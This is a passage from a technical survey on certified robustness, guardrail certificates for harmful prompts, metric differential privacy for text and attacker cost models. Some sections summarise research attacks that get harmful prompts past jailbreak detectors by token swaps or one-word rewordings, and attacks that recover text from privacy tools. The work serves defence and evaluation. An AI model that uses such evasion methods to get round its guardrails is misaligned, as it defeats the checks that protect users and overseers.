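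A radius can also be too large. One model trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is proven to be at least 87% accurate when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes within that limit that turn one digit into another.

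Their program took a test image, found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image to look more like it. One of the researchers also made 50 examples by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled the altered images. The model's labels matched theirs on 60% of the automated examples, according to the paper's introduction (the results section gives 63%), and on 12% of the handmade ones.

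The proof was correct, and the model kept the original label on 96% of the automated examples, as a model with such a certificate should. But at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so the original label was often no longer correct.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple model with this fault, which rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.4 can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new grey stroke at 0.4 on the black background. Rounding restores the original digit exactly, so the model is very robust, but a person sees the shades and may read a different digit.

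Training for robustness made this worse. On the automated examples where people's usual answer had changed, an undefended classifier agreed with the new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence whose developers had reported 60% accuracy under attacks of up to 0.4, agreed 8% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained models to resist larger and larger changes, the models agreed with people less and less.

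Most image certificates are much smaller than this. In one of the paper's ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of L2 length 19, while random noise of the same length is hard to see. A certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't force a model to give that goldfinch and that pineapple the same label, but it also doesn't cover most of the noise a person would ignore.

### Distance-oracle misalignment

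Tramèr and colleagues call this problem distance-oracle misalignment. The oracle is whatever determines the true label, such as a panel of people. A distance is aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. For a guardrail, each harmful prompt would have to be closer to every other harmful prompt than to any harmless one.

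Counting changed words fails this test. "How do I report a phishing email?" and "How do I write a phishing email?" differ by one word, while a paraphrase of either question might share almost no words with it. If a guardrail accepts the first question with a certificate that covers any one-word replacement, it must also accept the second, and the attack succeeds if the model behind the guardrail answers. A guardrail that correctly accepts the first question and blocks the second can't have a one-word certificate for either.

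A smaller radius avoids this but doesn't cover paraphrases. If the distance is misaligned, then for at least one input, any radius large enough to cover all the harmless changes also covers a change that matters.

The paper's lemma shows that building a fully aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Under such a distance, every input is closer to an example from its own class than to an example from any other class, so one labelled example per class is enough to label every new input correctly by its nearest example. A developer with an aligned distance for harmfulness could classify every possible prompt from one harmful example and one harmless one, and would therefore have little need for a certificate.

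The lemma concerns perfect alignment, so it doesn't rule out distances that are right most of the time, such as those used by the guardrails in the previous section with AUCs above 0.95. But a certificate covers every input within its radius, including the rare ones where the distance is wrong, and an attacker can look for those inputs.

### Certificates on wrong answers

A model can also issue a certificate for an input it has misclassified. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images so that a smoothed classifier would mislabel them and still report a large radius. Their attack keeps the change smooth and limits shifts in colour so that the picture looks natural, but it does not limit the change's L2 length. Such changes can have a large L2 length without being obvious. For example, lightening all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by five levels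 out of 255 makes a change with an L2 length of 1.09.

The table gives the average certified radius for natural images and for the altered ones.

| Images | Noise σ | Natural | Altered and mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
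| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified radii at every noise level. On ImageNet, the radii were about equal at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller for altered images at the other two. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

The attack also worked on classifiers with L∞ certificates. At a radius of 8/255, a group of nine small models gave natural images a correct, certified label 28% of the time on average, and gave altered images a wrong, certified label 33% of the time.

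All of these certificates are still true. If an altered image has a certified radius of 0.65, every image within that distance gets the same wrong label, so the original, which the model labelled correctly, must be farther away. The attacker therefore made a fairly large change, but an operator who sees only the altered image can't tell whether there was an attack.

Cullen and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper that a certificate gives a distance to the nearest input with a different label but no evidence that the current label is right. Their example is a classifier that gives the same class 75% of the vote on every input. At σ = 0.5, this classifier would have a certified radius of 0.34 everywhere, even though it would be useless. Similarly, a guardrail could accept a jailbreak, and that decision could have a valid certificate.

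Publishing certificates can help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses the certified radius at each point to skip the region where the label can't change. Once the attack finds a mislabelled image, it uses the radius there to move back towards the original while keeping the wrong label. It produced the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. The paper recommends keeping certificates and vote shares confidential.

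A certificate's radius does not seem to measure how much effort an attack takes. An attacker who minimises the size of a change has to go beyond the radius, but finding a larger change may take no more work than finding a smaller one. The 2025 paper is inconsistent on this point. It rejects the idea that a certificate measures effort, but elsewhere calls the size of the certified region a reliable proxy for the attacker's cost.

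Cullen and colleagues accept the main objection to this criticism, that a partial guarantee is better than none, but worry that people will read "certified" as "secure" and neglect other defences. A certificate is valuable when the attacker must keep a change small. For example, someone trying to get a copyrighted photograph past a copy detector needs the picture to look the same. A certificate helps less against someone asking a chatbot for a phishing email, who can rewrite the whole request.

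### Distances learned from human judgement

If pixel distances don't match what people see, one option is to learn a distance that does. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS, which runs two images through a neural network, normalizes the activations in each layer and takes the Euclidean distance between the two sets. In a study with online workers, LPIPS correlated well with how noticeable people found seven kinds of adversarial change.

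Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a classifier on attacks that stay within a fixed LPIPS distance. They tested it on 100 classes of ImageNet against five other types of attack, including recolouring and small spatial distortions, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier withstood all five. It scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for training on L2 attacks and 0.5% for training on L∞ attacks. This large improvement is good evidence that a better distance produces broader robustness, especially since the training had used none of the five attack types.

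Even so, about two thirds of the images failed, and these test results don't certify robustness. One of the team's own attacks within the LPIPS limit reduced the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy. The approach also leaves out visible changes that don't alter the label, such as a sticker on part of an object, and rewording a prompt is a change of this kind.

A learned distance is also a neural network, which an attacker can fool. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo et al., 2023) tested DreamSim, which compares images by the cosine distance between embeddings from three encoders. For the test data, people judged which of two variants looked more like a reference image. DreamSim agreed with them 96.2% of the time. An attack of L2 length 0.5 on the reference image reduced agreement to 46.3%, and an attack of length 2 reduced it to 0.9%.

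Their replacement, LipSim, limits how fast the embedding can change. A function f has a Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every x and δ, so a change of length 0.1 to the input moves the output by at most 0.1L. LipSim trains an encoder with L = 1 to imitate DreamSim, and scales its embeddings to length one. The cosine distance to a fixed image then can't change by more than the L2 length of the attack. LipSim can also calculate a certified radius from a single set of embeddings, without any noisy copies. It divides the difference between the reference's distances to the two variants by the Euclidean distance between the variants' embeddings. If the distances are 0.5 and 0.3 and the variants are 0.8 apart, the radius is 0.25.

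LipSim agreed with people 85.6% of the time without an attack, 82.9% under attacks of length 0.5 and 72.2% under attacks of length 2. It did far better than DreamSim under attack, but about ten points worse without one. With settings that favour robustness, it gave correct, certified answers on 66.4% of the examples at a radius of 36/255 and on 23.5% at 108/255.

These radii are again L2 distances in pixel space. LipSim compares images using a learned distance that is closer to human judgement, but its proof still limits the attacker by L2 distance. A proof stated in the learned distance would instead require showing that this distance stays small for every change that people would ignore.

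### From an embedding radius to changed words

For a guardrail that applies a threshold to Euclidean distance, a certificate in embedding space takes one line of arithmetic. If a prompt's embedding is 0.3 inside the threshold, no movement shorter than 0.3 can take it outside. Relating this to text requires a bound on how far an edit can move the embedding:

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L · e(x, x′),

where e counts the edits between two texts and L is now a Lipschitz constant per edit. The decision holds for any k edits with kL < 0.3. If L is 0.1, the guardrail has a certificate for two edits. If L is 0.5, it has none, because a single word might move the embedding past the threshold. The bound doesn't prove that such a word exists, only that this argument can't rule it out.

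A low L isn't always desirable either. An encoder that separates the two phishing questions has to move the embedding a long way when "report" becomes "write", and L must be at least as large as that movement.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* shows how small an embedding radius can be in practice. Its proof covers a small linear model that reads a comment word by word and updates a running state. The effect of a disturbance stays bounded if the largest absolute row sum of the update matrix is below 1. When the model was trained without a constraint on this sum, it was 1.091, so an early disturbance could grow about 260-fold over 64 words.

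Holding the row sum just below 1 raised the share of correctly classified comments with a certificate from 41% to 59% at a radius of 0.0001 per coordinate, and from 0.3% to 26% at 0.001. But 0.0001 is less than the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it, and even 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms.

The paper's jailbreak detector is a larger, related model that the proof doesn't cover. When an attack could shift the embeddings by up to 0.5 in L2 distance, the average score of 20 harmful prompts fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still caught every one. By swapping whole tokens (words or pieces of words), an attacker who could see only the detector's scores got 93% of 30 direct harmful requests through within ten steps. An attacker with the model's weights got all of them through. Neither attack worked on requests wrapped in role-play templates. Many of the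 altered prompts scored as similar in meaning to the originals, but this is weaker evidence that they were still harmful than a harmful response from a language model would be.

### Certificates counted in edits

Other researchers avoid the conversion by stating the certificate in edits. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, use the number of characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They divide each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a single edit can change the final scores, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. If the winning class leads by 2.5 and an edit can reduce the lead by at most 1, two edits can't change the answer.

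The method needs only one pass through the model and is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, it classified 38.8% of articles correctly with a certificate covering one character edit, and 13.9% with a certificate covering two. These guarantees are about text, but an attacker needs more than two edits to replace even one short word.

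Smoothing can be adapted to words by deleting some of them at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose a classifier votes on random selections of 10 words from a 50-word prompt, and "harmful" gets 98% of the votes. If an attacker replaces two words, the chance that a selection contains neither is (40 × 39)/(50 × 49), or 64%. At most 36% of the votes can change, so "harmful" keeps at least 62% and wins. With three replacements, up to 50% of the votes can change, and the remaining 48% is not enough. The prompt therefore has a certificate for two replaced words, whatever the new words are. (A real system would also have to allow for errors in estimating the vote.)

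*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies a more elaborate scheme of this type to jailbreaks and states its radius in token edits. Keeping fewer tokens in each selection makes the vote harder to change but gives the classifier less to read, so the developers tune the number on a validation set. *CluCERT* (2025) also measures distance in modified tokens, and its certificate holds however the attacker picks them.

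A certificate whose radius is counted in words fits attacks that change a few words of a fixed text, but it fits poorly when the attacker rewrites the prompt, because a paraphrase can easily change more words than the radius allows. The phishing questions also still differ by one word.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) checks alignment directly, using a list of edits that the developer writes. For each text, it measures the largest squared distance that any meaning-preserving edit on the list moves the embedding, and the smallest squared distance that any meaning-changing edit moves it. If the second distance is larger, the embedding separates the two kinds of edit at that text. For example, if paraphrases move a prompt's embedding by up to 0.10 and changes of meaning move it by at least 0.25, the gap is 0.15. This tests the property a guardrail needs and can quickly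 expose a bad encoder, but the proof covers only the edits on the list.

### Certifying a region of harmful prompts

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, start from the same objection, that a small ball around a text's representation has no clear meaning. They instead collect the internal activations of 10,000 known harmful texts, draw a box around them, and check whether a guardrail classifier flags every point in the box. The classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b, so the lowest value in a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ is

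z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If z_min is above the threshold, the whole box passes the check. The tests covered three classifiers, built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, with one box or several smaller ones. Every configuration failed, even though the Llama classifier had an AUC of 0.994 on its test set.

A box can fail even if no real text gets through. For example, with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0, harmful texts at (1, 0) and (2, 3) score 2 and 1, so a threshold of 0 catches both. The box around them includes the corner (1, 3), which scores −1, but there may be no text at that point.

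However, the classifiers had missed some of the harmful texts used to draw the boxes, with scores as low as 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any box containing those texts had to fail. The result confirms that the classifiers make mistakes, which running them on the same 10,000 texts would also have shown. The check would be more informative for a classifier that caught every known example.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful activations and calculated how much of each one the classifier would flag: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold for BERT raised its share to 100%, but the classifier then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts.

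Like an AUC, these shares are averages, so they don't measure how hard it is to find a text that gets through. The check also covers only the last layer, so it gives no guarantee about where the encoder puts a new prompt.

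## Text privacy guarantees measured in embedding distance

Developers also use embedding distance to define privacy guarantees. A company that sends customer messages to an outside model may want to hide exactly what people wrote, and some tools do this by replacing words with random neighbours in embedding space before sending the text. These tools come with a proven bound on what someone reading the altered text can infer, however clever that reader is. But the bound depends on a distance between embeddings, so its main parameter, ε, can look strict or lax depending on the scale of that distance.

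### From databases to distances

Under ordinary differential privacy, changing one person's record in a database can change the probability of any output of a randomised procedure by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε is small, a reader who already knows every other record learns little about the remaining one from the output.

Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics* (2013), extended the idea from changed records to any kind of distance. A mechanism M satisfies metric differential privacy if

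Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

for all inputs x and x′ and every output y. Inputs that are close together must produce similar outputs, while distant inputs may produce very different ones. If ε·d is 2, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who knew that the input was either x or x′, and thought them equally likely, could then be at most 88% sure after seeing the output.

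The definition is easiest to judge when the distance is physical. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and Bordenabe, 2012) adds random noise to a phone user's location, so that the protection within a radius depends on the radius. Someone might be willing to reveal that they are in Paris but want to hide where in the city they are. With ε = 1 per kilometre, the factor is at most 1.2 for two places 200 metres apart and 148 for two places 5 kilometres apart. A user can look at a map and decide whether that is enough. If the app measures in metres, ε becomes 0.001 per metre and the protection stays the same.

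### Replacing words with noisy neighbours

*Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) applies this definition to words. Its mechanism looks up the embedding φ(w) of a word w and adds a random vector z, drawn with density proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖). It then returns the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. In the paper's examples, "encryption" becomes "ciphertexts" at one noise level and "cryptographically" at a lower one.

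The proof uses the triangle inequality, which implies that the distances from any point to φ(w) and φ(w′) differ by at most ‖φ(w) − φ(w′)‖. The noise is therefore at most e^(ε‖φ(w) − φ(w′)‖) times as likely to reach that point from one word as from the other. Summing over all the points nearest to a given word gives the same bound for the probability of returning that word. Cosine distance wouldn't work here because it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, two directions at a right angle are 1 apart, but each is only 0.29 from the direction halfway between them.

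The mechanism hides the exact word but still reveals its neighbourhood in the embedding space, as Feyisetan and colleagues acknowledge. If it replaces "chemotherapy" with "radiotherapy", a reader can guess that the writer has cancer.

*Leveraging Hierarchical Representations for Preserving Privacy and Utility in Text* (Feyisetan, Diethe and Drake, 2019) describes a second version, which uses embeddings in the Poincaré ball and draws the noise in hyperbolic space. These embeddings arrange words in a hierarchy, and the mechanism is meant to replace a specific word with a more general one. For example, a weather request that mentions Ohio might then refer only to "a state". The paper proves the same kind of guarantee for hyperbolic distance and reports more than 20 times greater expected privacy than the Euclidean version at comparable worst-case statistics.

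### Changing ε without changing the mechanism

Suppose a tool uses ε = 2 and two words are at distance 1, so the factor is at most 7.4. A second tool multiplies every embedding by 5 and makes the noise five times as long. Each noisy point still has the same nearest word, so every replacement is as likely as it was in the first tool. The two words are now 5 apart, so the second tool's ε is 0.4, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. A buyer who compared the two specifications might think the second tool is five times as strict.

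If the developer multiplies the embeddings by five but leaves ε at 2, the noise is a fifth as large relative to the gaps between words. The bound for the same two words rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The guarantee depends only on the product of ε and d, so multiplying d by a constant and dividing ε by the same constant leaves it unchanged. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues therefore leave ε out of their general definition, noting that a scaled metric is also a metric. This ambiguity in scale resembles the one in recommender systems, where rescaling changed the cosine similarities but not the predictions.

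Different embeddings are rarely scaled copies of each other, so there is usually no exact conversion. *BRR* proposes an approximate one. *BRR* (2021), which presents a privacy tool for phones and other devices, multiplies ε by an aggregate of the distances between all pairs of words and sets the result equal for the two mechanisms. Take a vocabulary of three words, and let the aggregate be the average:

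| Pair | Distance in embedding A | Distance in embedding B | Bound in A at ε = 1 | Bound in B at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hockey, football | 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| hockey, encryption | 6 | 7 | 403 | 1,097 |
| football, encryption | 6 | 6 | 403 | 403 |

A and B have the same average distance, so the method would treat ε = 1 as equivalent in both. But B better protects the choice between the two sports, while A better protects the choice between hockey and encryption.

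The noise in Feyisetan and colleagues' mechanism also grows with the number of coordinates, n. The noise vector has an average length of n/ε, which at ε = 5 is 10 for a 50-coordinate embedding and 60 for a 300-coordinate one. This is partly why they use values of ε as high as 52 with the larger embedding. *Driving Context into Text-to-Text Privatization* (2023) found that switching from word embeddings to word-sense embeddings widened the usable range of ε by a factor of about ten, although the privacy statistics followed the same curve.

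At some values of ε, the theorem no longer guarantees meaningful protection. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that an attack recovered little of the original text even at ε = 75, scoring below 0.25 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The paper's embeddings have length one, so any two are at most 2 apart, and the worst-case bound for a single embedding is e¹⁵⁰, a number with 66 digits. A bound this large doesn't explain the low score, though the score may still be good evidence of protection against that attack.

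### Long texts and recognisable authors

Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) point out in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* that the distance between two texts is usually the sum of the distances between their words. At a fixed ε, the bound therefore weakens as texts get longer. If two 20-word messages differ by a distance of 1 at every position, then at ε = 2 the factor can reach e⁴⁰, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. The mechanism also returns as many words as it receives, so the guarantee doesn't cover two texts of different lengths.

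Mattern and colleagues then trained a language model to identify who wrote altered film reviews, using 10,000 reviews by ten people. One attacker trained the model on the original reviews. The adaptive attacker knew which tool had altered the text and ran the training reviews through the same tool before training the model on them. The table gives a correlation score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how well a similar model, also trained on altered text, could tell positive reviews from negative ones.

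| Embedding | ε | Author, ordinary attacker | Author, adaptive attacker | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| GloVe (Euclidean) | 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| GloVe (Euclidean) | 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GloVe (Euclidean) | 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Poincaré, unknown words kept | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Poincaré, unknown words removed | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
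| Poincaré, unknown words removed | 8 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Testing against the ordinary attacker makes the tool look far safer than it is. At ε = 10 with GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, the ordinary attacker scored 0.28 and the adaptive one scored 0.90. At ε = 6, the altered reviews had lost most of their sentiment, but the adaptive attacker could still often identify the author.

The adaptive attacker did better against the hyperbolic version at ε = 0.5 than against GloVe at ε = 6, even though the hyperbolic setting looks twelve times as strict. Part of the reason is that the hyperbolic version's vocabulary of about 10,000 words leaves out common words such as "the". When the tool left unknown words in place, the author was almost as easy to recognise as in the original text. Removing them made the author harder to recognise, but raising ε from 0.5 to 8 then made hardly any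 difference, which is odd. Mattern and colleagues had to rebuild both mechanisms and say their copies may differ from the originals, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

The paper's own alternative uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text. On the same reviews, it scored between 0.62 and 0.66 for the adaptive attacker, which is no better than GloVe at ε = 6, though the paraphrases kept more of the sentiment.

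### What later attacks recovered

Other attackers try to recover the original words. In *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked two tools that pick each replacement at random from a list, favouring words similar to the original. Their attack scores each possible original by how likely it is to produce the observed replacement and how common it is. If a rare word produces the replacement 30% of the time and a word ten times as common produces it 10% of the time, the more common word is the better guess. A trained model then checks which possible originals fit the surrounding text.

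Against one tool at ε = 4, the attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive words in a set of film reviews after learning from only 1,000 similar sentences. Tong and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knew the exact word frequencies could have recovered at most 52.5%.

*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) compared four word-level tools at equal values of ε, with the same nominal total for every document, regardless of length. The table shows the results at an average of ε = 1 per word on 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten people, the most prolific of whom wrote 17% of the reviews.

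| Tool | Cosine similarity to original | Author identified, ordinary attacker | Author identified, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feyisetan and colleagues' word mechanism | 0.17 | 20.2% | 73.5% |
| The same with a Mahalanobis distance | 0.17 | 20.9% | 73.3% |
| SanText, improved version | 0.42 | 43.2% | 82.9% |
| 1-Diffractor | 0.86 | 71.0% | 92.3% |

On unaltered reviews, the attacker identified the author 95.0% of the time. The same ε therefore describes one tool that produces nearly unrelated text and another, 1-Diffractor, that barely changes it. 1-Diffractor places words along a line and adds noise in that single dimension, so a unit of distance there has little to do with a unit in a 300-coordinate embedding. (The improved version of SanText also alters only the words it considers most sensitive, which makes its texts easier to recognise.)

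Meisenbacher and colleagues then gave language models three pairs of altered and original texts and asked them to restore the other altered texts. On office emails by 28 people, their rewriting raised the ordinary attacker's success against 1-Diffractor at ε = 1 from 13.0% to 32.3%, close to the 38.0% for unaltered emails. But it often lowered the adaptive attacker's success. On the Yelp reviews, rewriting the output of Feyisetan and colleagues' mechanism cut that attacker's success from 73.5% to 25.6%, probably because the model replaced traces of the author's style with its own.

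This drop helps only if the defender rewrites the text before releasing it. An attacker who has the altered text can skip that step and keep the 73.5%. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend rewriting as an extra layer of protection. It leaves the formal guarantee intact, since processing the output further can't weaken differential privacy.

### The case for the guarantee

None of these attacks disproves the theorem. Feyisetan and colleagues state their metric, say that the meaning of ε depends on it, and don't claim privacy in the classical sense. They also suggest choosing ε by observing the mechanism's outputs. They ran it 1,000 times on each word and counted how often it returned the word unchanged and how many different replacements it produced. With 50-coordinate GloVe embeddings at ε = 5, it produced at least 300 different outputs for every word and returned no word unchanged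 more than half the time. For a fixed tool and embedding, ε works well as a control setting, as the GloVe rows in Mattern and colleagues' results show.

These counts reasonably indicate how much the tool alters the text, but they aren't enough to compare metrics. *TEM* (2021) notes that the hyperbolic version was compared with the Euclidean one using the probability of leaving a word unchanged, and argues that this can't guarantee a fair comparison. A tool could change every word and still be easy to reverse if each replacement has only one likely original word.

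Measuring leakage with the same attack on each tool is more informative. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) tested six tools that rewrite text under local differential privacy, the stricter kind, which treats every pair of inputs as equally close. An attacker sees a rewritten text and guesses which of two candidates it came from. A success rate of p corresponds to a measured ε of ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% gives zero and 75% gives 1.1. Li and colleagues estimated p cautiously from 10,000 trials, which limits the measured ε to about 7.5.

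Two tools that add noise to a whole sentence's embedding, ADePT and DP-BART, had measured values near zero even at a nominal ε of 1,000. The tools that work word by word leaked much more, partly because their ε applies to each word. In one example at ε = 1,000, the input was a customer's review with a request not to share their name or email address. DP-Prompt returned the text with only the capitalization changed, while DP-BART produced an unrelated fragment about the White House.

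DP-BART appeared safe largely because of its decoder, which turns a noisy embedding back into text. When Li and colleagues attacked the noisy embeddings directly, those from both sentence-level tools became almost fully distinguishable as ε rose. An operator who stored or shared the embeddings would lose most of the protection, even though ε was the same.

The tools ranked much the same when Li and colleagues changed the number of candidates, how they chose them, and whether a language model or an embedding model made the guess. This is good evidence that calibration can make settings comparable for that kind of attack. But the leakage measured this way is still a lower limit. On the film reviews, Tong and colleagues' attack recovered 46% more words than the best earlier one, so a tool calibrated against the earlier attack would have looked much safer than it was.

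Calibration can also compare tools that share no metric. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) scrambles individual characters at random, so that a language model can restore many common words but fewer rare ones, such as names. It compares this method with a word-level tool by measuring how many sensitive terms a model can reconstruct and how closely summaries of the protected text match summaries of the original. The character-level method kept summaries accurate at higher levels of privacy.

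### Evidence of protection from a real attacker

A hospital that wants to send patients' messages to an outside model first has to decide what to hide, because a tool that conceals a diagnosis may not conceal who wrote the message. Mattern and colleagues note that sentence structure alone can identify an author, and word-by-word replacement leaves most of that structure intact. The hospital then needs to test the tool on whole messages, against attackers who know the tool and its settings and have trained on its output.

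Feyisetan and colleagues used an auditor, a classifier that tries to tell whether a system had trained on a user's search queries. The safest AUC for an auditor is 0.5, which is no better than chance, but they treat lower as better. Their auditor's AUC was 0.98 at ε = 52, 0.61 at ε = 29 and 0.04 at ε = 12. An AUC of 0.04 means that the auditor ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, so an attacker who learned to reverse its scores would reach 0.96.

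Patients also write more than once, but Feyisetan and colleagues model each user as contributing a single word and don't extend the guarantee to everything a user sends. If a patient names the same illness in three messages, the attacker gets three independently altered copies of one word. At ε = 2, the bound for telling that illness from another at distance 1 rises from about 7.4 (e²) to about 403 (e⁶).

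## What attackers pay in money, time and computation

A certificate or privacy guarantee can be correct about a distance without showing how much work an attack takes. Developers need evidence about attackers, such as the price of a new account or the hours an expert spends on a jailbreak, before they can conclude that a distant text is hard to produce.

### When distance is evidence of cost

Suppose an attacker starts with a harmful text x₀ that the guardrail blocks, and looks for another text x that serves the same purpose and passes. As before, C(x) is what the attacker spends to find and send x. Distance is evidence of cost if some increasing function h satisfies

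C(x) ≥ h(d(φ(x₀), φ(x)))

for every useful text x that the attacker can reach. An operator is free to choose the penalty function g, but h depends on facts about attackers, so the operator has to estimate it.

If this condition holds, a distance threshold puts a lower bound on the attack cost K. Let the guardrail accept texts within t of a safe reference point c. By the triangle inequality, if d satisfies it, the attacker has to move the embedding by at least d(φ(x₀), c) − t, so

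K ≥ h(d(φ(x₀), c) − t).

The bank example shows how easily the condition fails. Let d be the angle between two embeddings, which satisfies the triangle inequality. The phishing request is at 90° to the reference point, and the guardrail accepts anything within about 41°, so an attacker has to turn the embedding by at least 49°. The rewording at (0, 5) turned it by 127°. If that rewording took a minute to write, h(127°) is at most one minute, and since h is increasing, h(49°) is at most one minute too. Both limits would hold even if a hundred other rewordings took a day each and longer distances took more time on average.

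The condition can hold when the attacker pays for each change separately. If a fraud detector reads ten account details and changing any one of them costs at least $5, an attacker who changes k details pays at least 5 × k dollars. The distance is then the number of changed details, and h(k) = 5k. The condition rarely holds for prompts, because an attacker can replace every word for almost nothing.

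### Cost models before and after norms

Early research on attacks against classifiers modelled the attacker's costs. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a cost to alter a message and gains if it gets through. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examined how many queries an attacker needs to find the lowest-cost message that passes a filter, or one with nearly as low a cost. It defined cost as a weighted sum of the changes to a message's features. This sum is also a distance, but its weights represent how much each change costs the attacker.

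In 2013, researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network, and most of the field turned to norms such as L2 and L∞ to measure such changes. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) trace this shift in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* and explain that the norms were meant to capture whether a person would notice the change. If a norm limit is used as a model of attacker cost, every change within the radius is free and every larger change is impossible.

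Kireev and colleagues consider attackers' costs for tabular data, such as payment records. In their example, a fraudster tries to send $200 from an Android phone. The fraudster cares about how much switching to an iPhone costs and how much money the payment brings in. It makes little sense to ask whether the switch is imperceptible.

Their attacker pays c(x, x′) to turn record x into x′, and gains g(x′) if the classifier accepts it. The utility of the attack is

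u = g(x′) − c(x, x′).

One kind of attacker has a fixed budget, while another attacks whenever the utility reaches a chosen margin τ. The costs don't have to be symmetric, as distances are, since raising a value may cost more than lowering it. They can also grow exponentially, provided the attacker's real expenses do.

For the payments data, Kireev and colleagues put a change of device at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a new payment card at about $20, the going rate on US darknet markets. Making all three changes to a $200 payment would cost $20.30 and leave the fraudster $179.70. On a $15 payment, the fraudster would lose money by buying a new card, but changing only the email domain and device would leave $14.70.

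The table shows how often their attack succeeded on about 600,000 payments and 3,400 Twitter accounts, averaged over three types of undefended classifier.

| Limit on the attacker's spending | Payment fraud | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| Lower budget ($10 for fraud, $1,000 for bots) | 45% | 80% |
| Higher budget ($30 for fraud, $10,000 for bots) | 57% | 85% |
| No more than the gain | 56% | 22% |
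| No limit | 68% | 87% |

A $10 budget can't buy a new card, so the 45% success rate on payments came from changes that cost cents. The bot results show the difference between an attack that is possible and one that pays. With unlimited money the attack succeeded 87% of the time, but it covered its costs only 22% of the time. (The gain here is the account's number of followers, which in effect values a follower at a dollar, so the 22% depends heavily on that choice.)

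In the third dataset, which has 300,000 home-loan applications, the average profit from a successful attack was between $400,000 and $600,000. These figures count the whole loan as profit, so they are probably too high for attackers who would have to repay some of it.

A simple defence is to ignore every feature an attacker can change. For bot detection, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so Kireev and colleagues saw no room for a better defence. Accuracy fell more for payments, from 75.5% to 68.5%, and for loans, from 68.0% to 55.6%, which is not far above chance.

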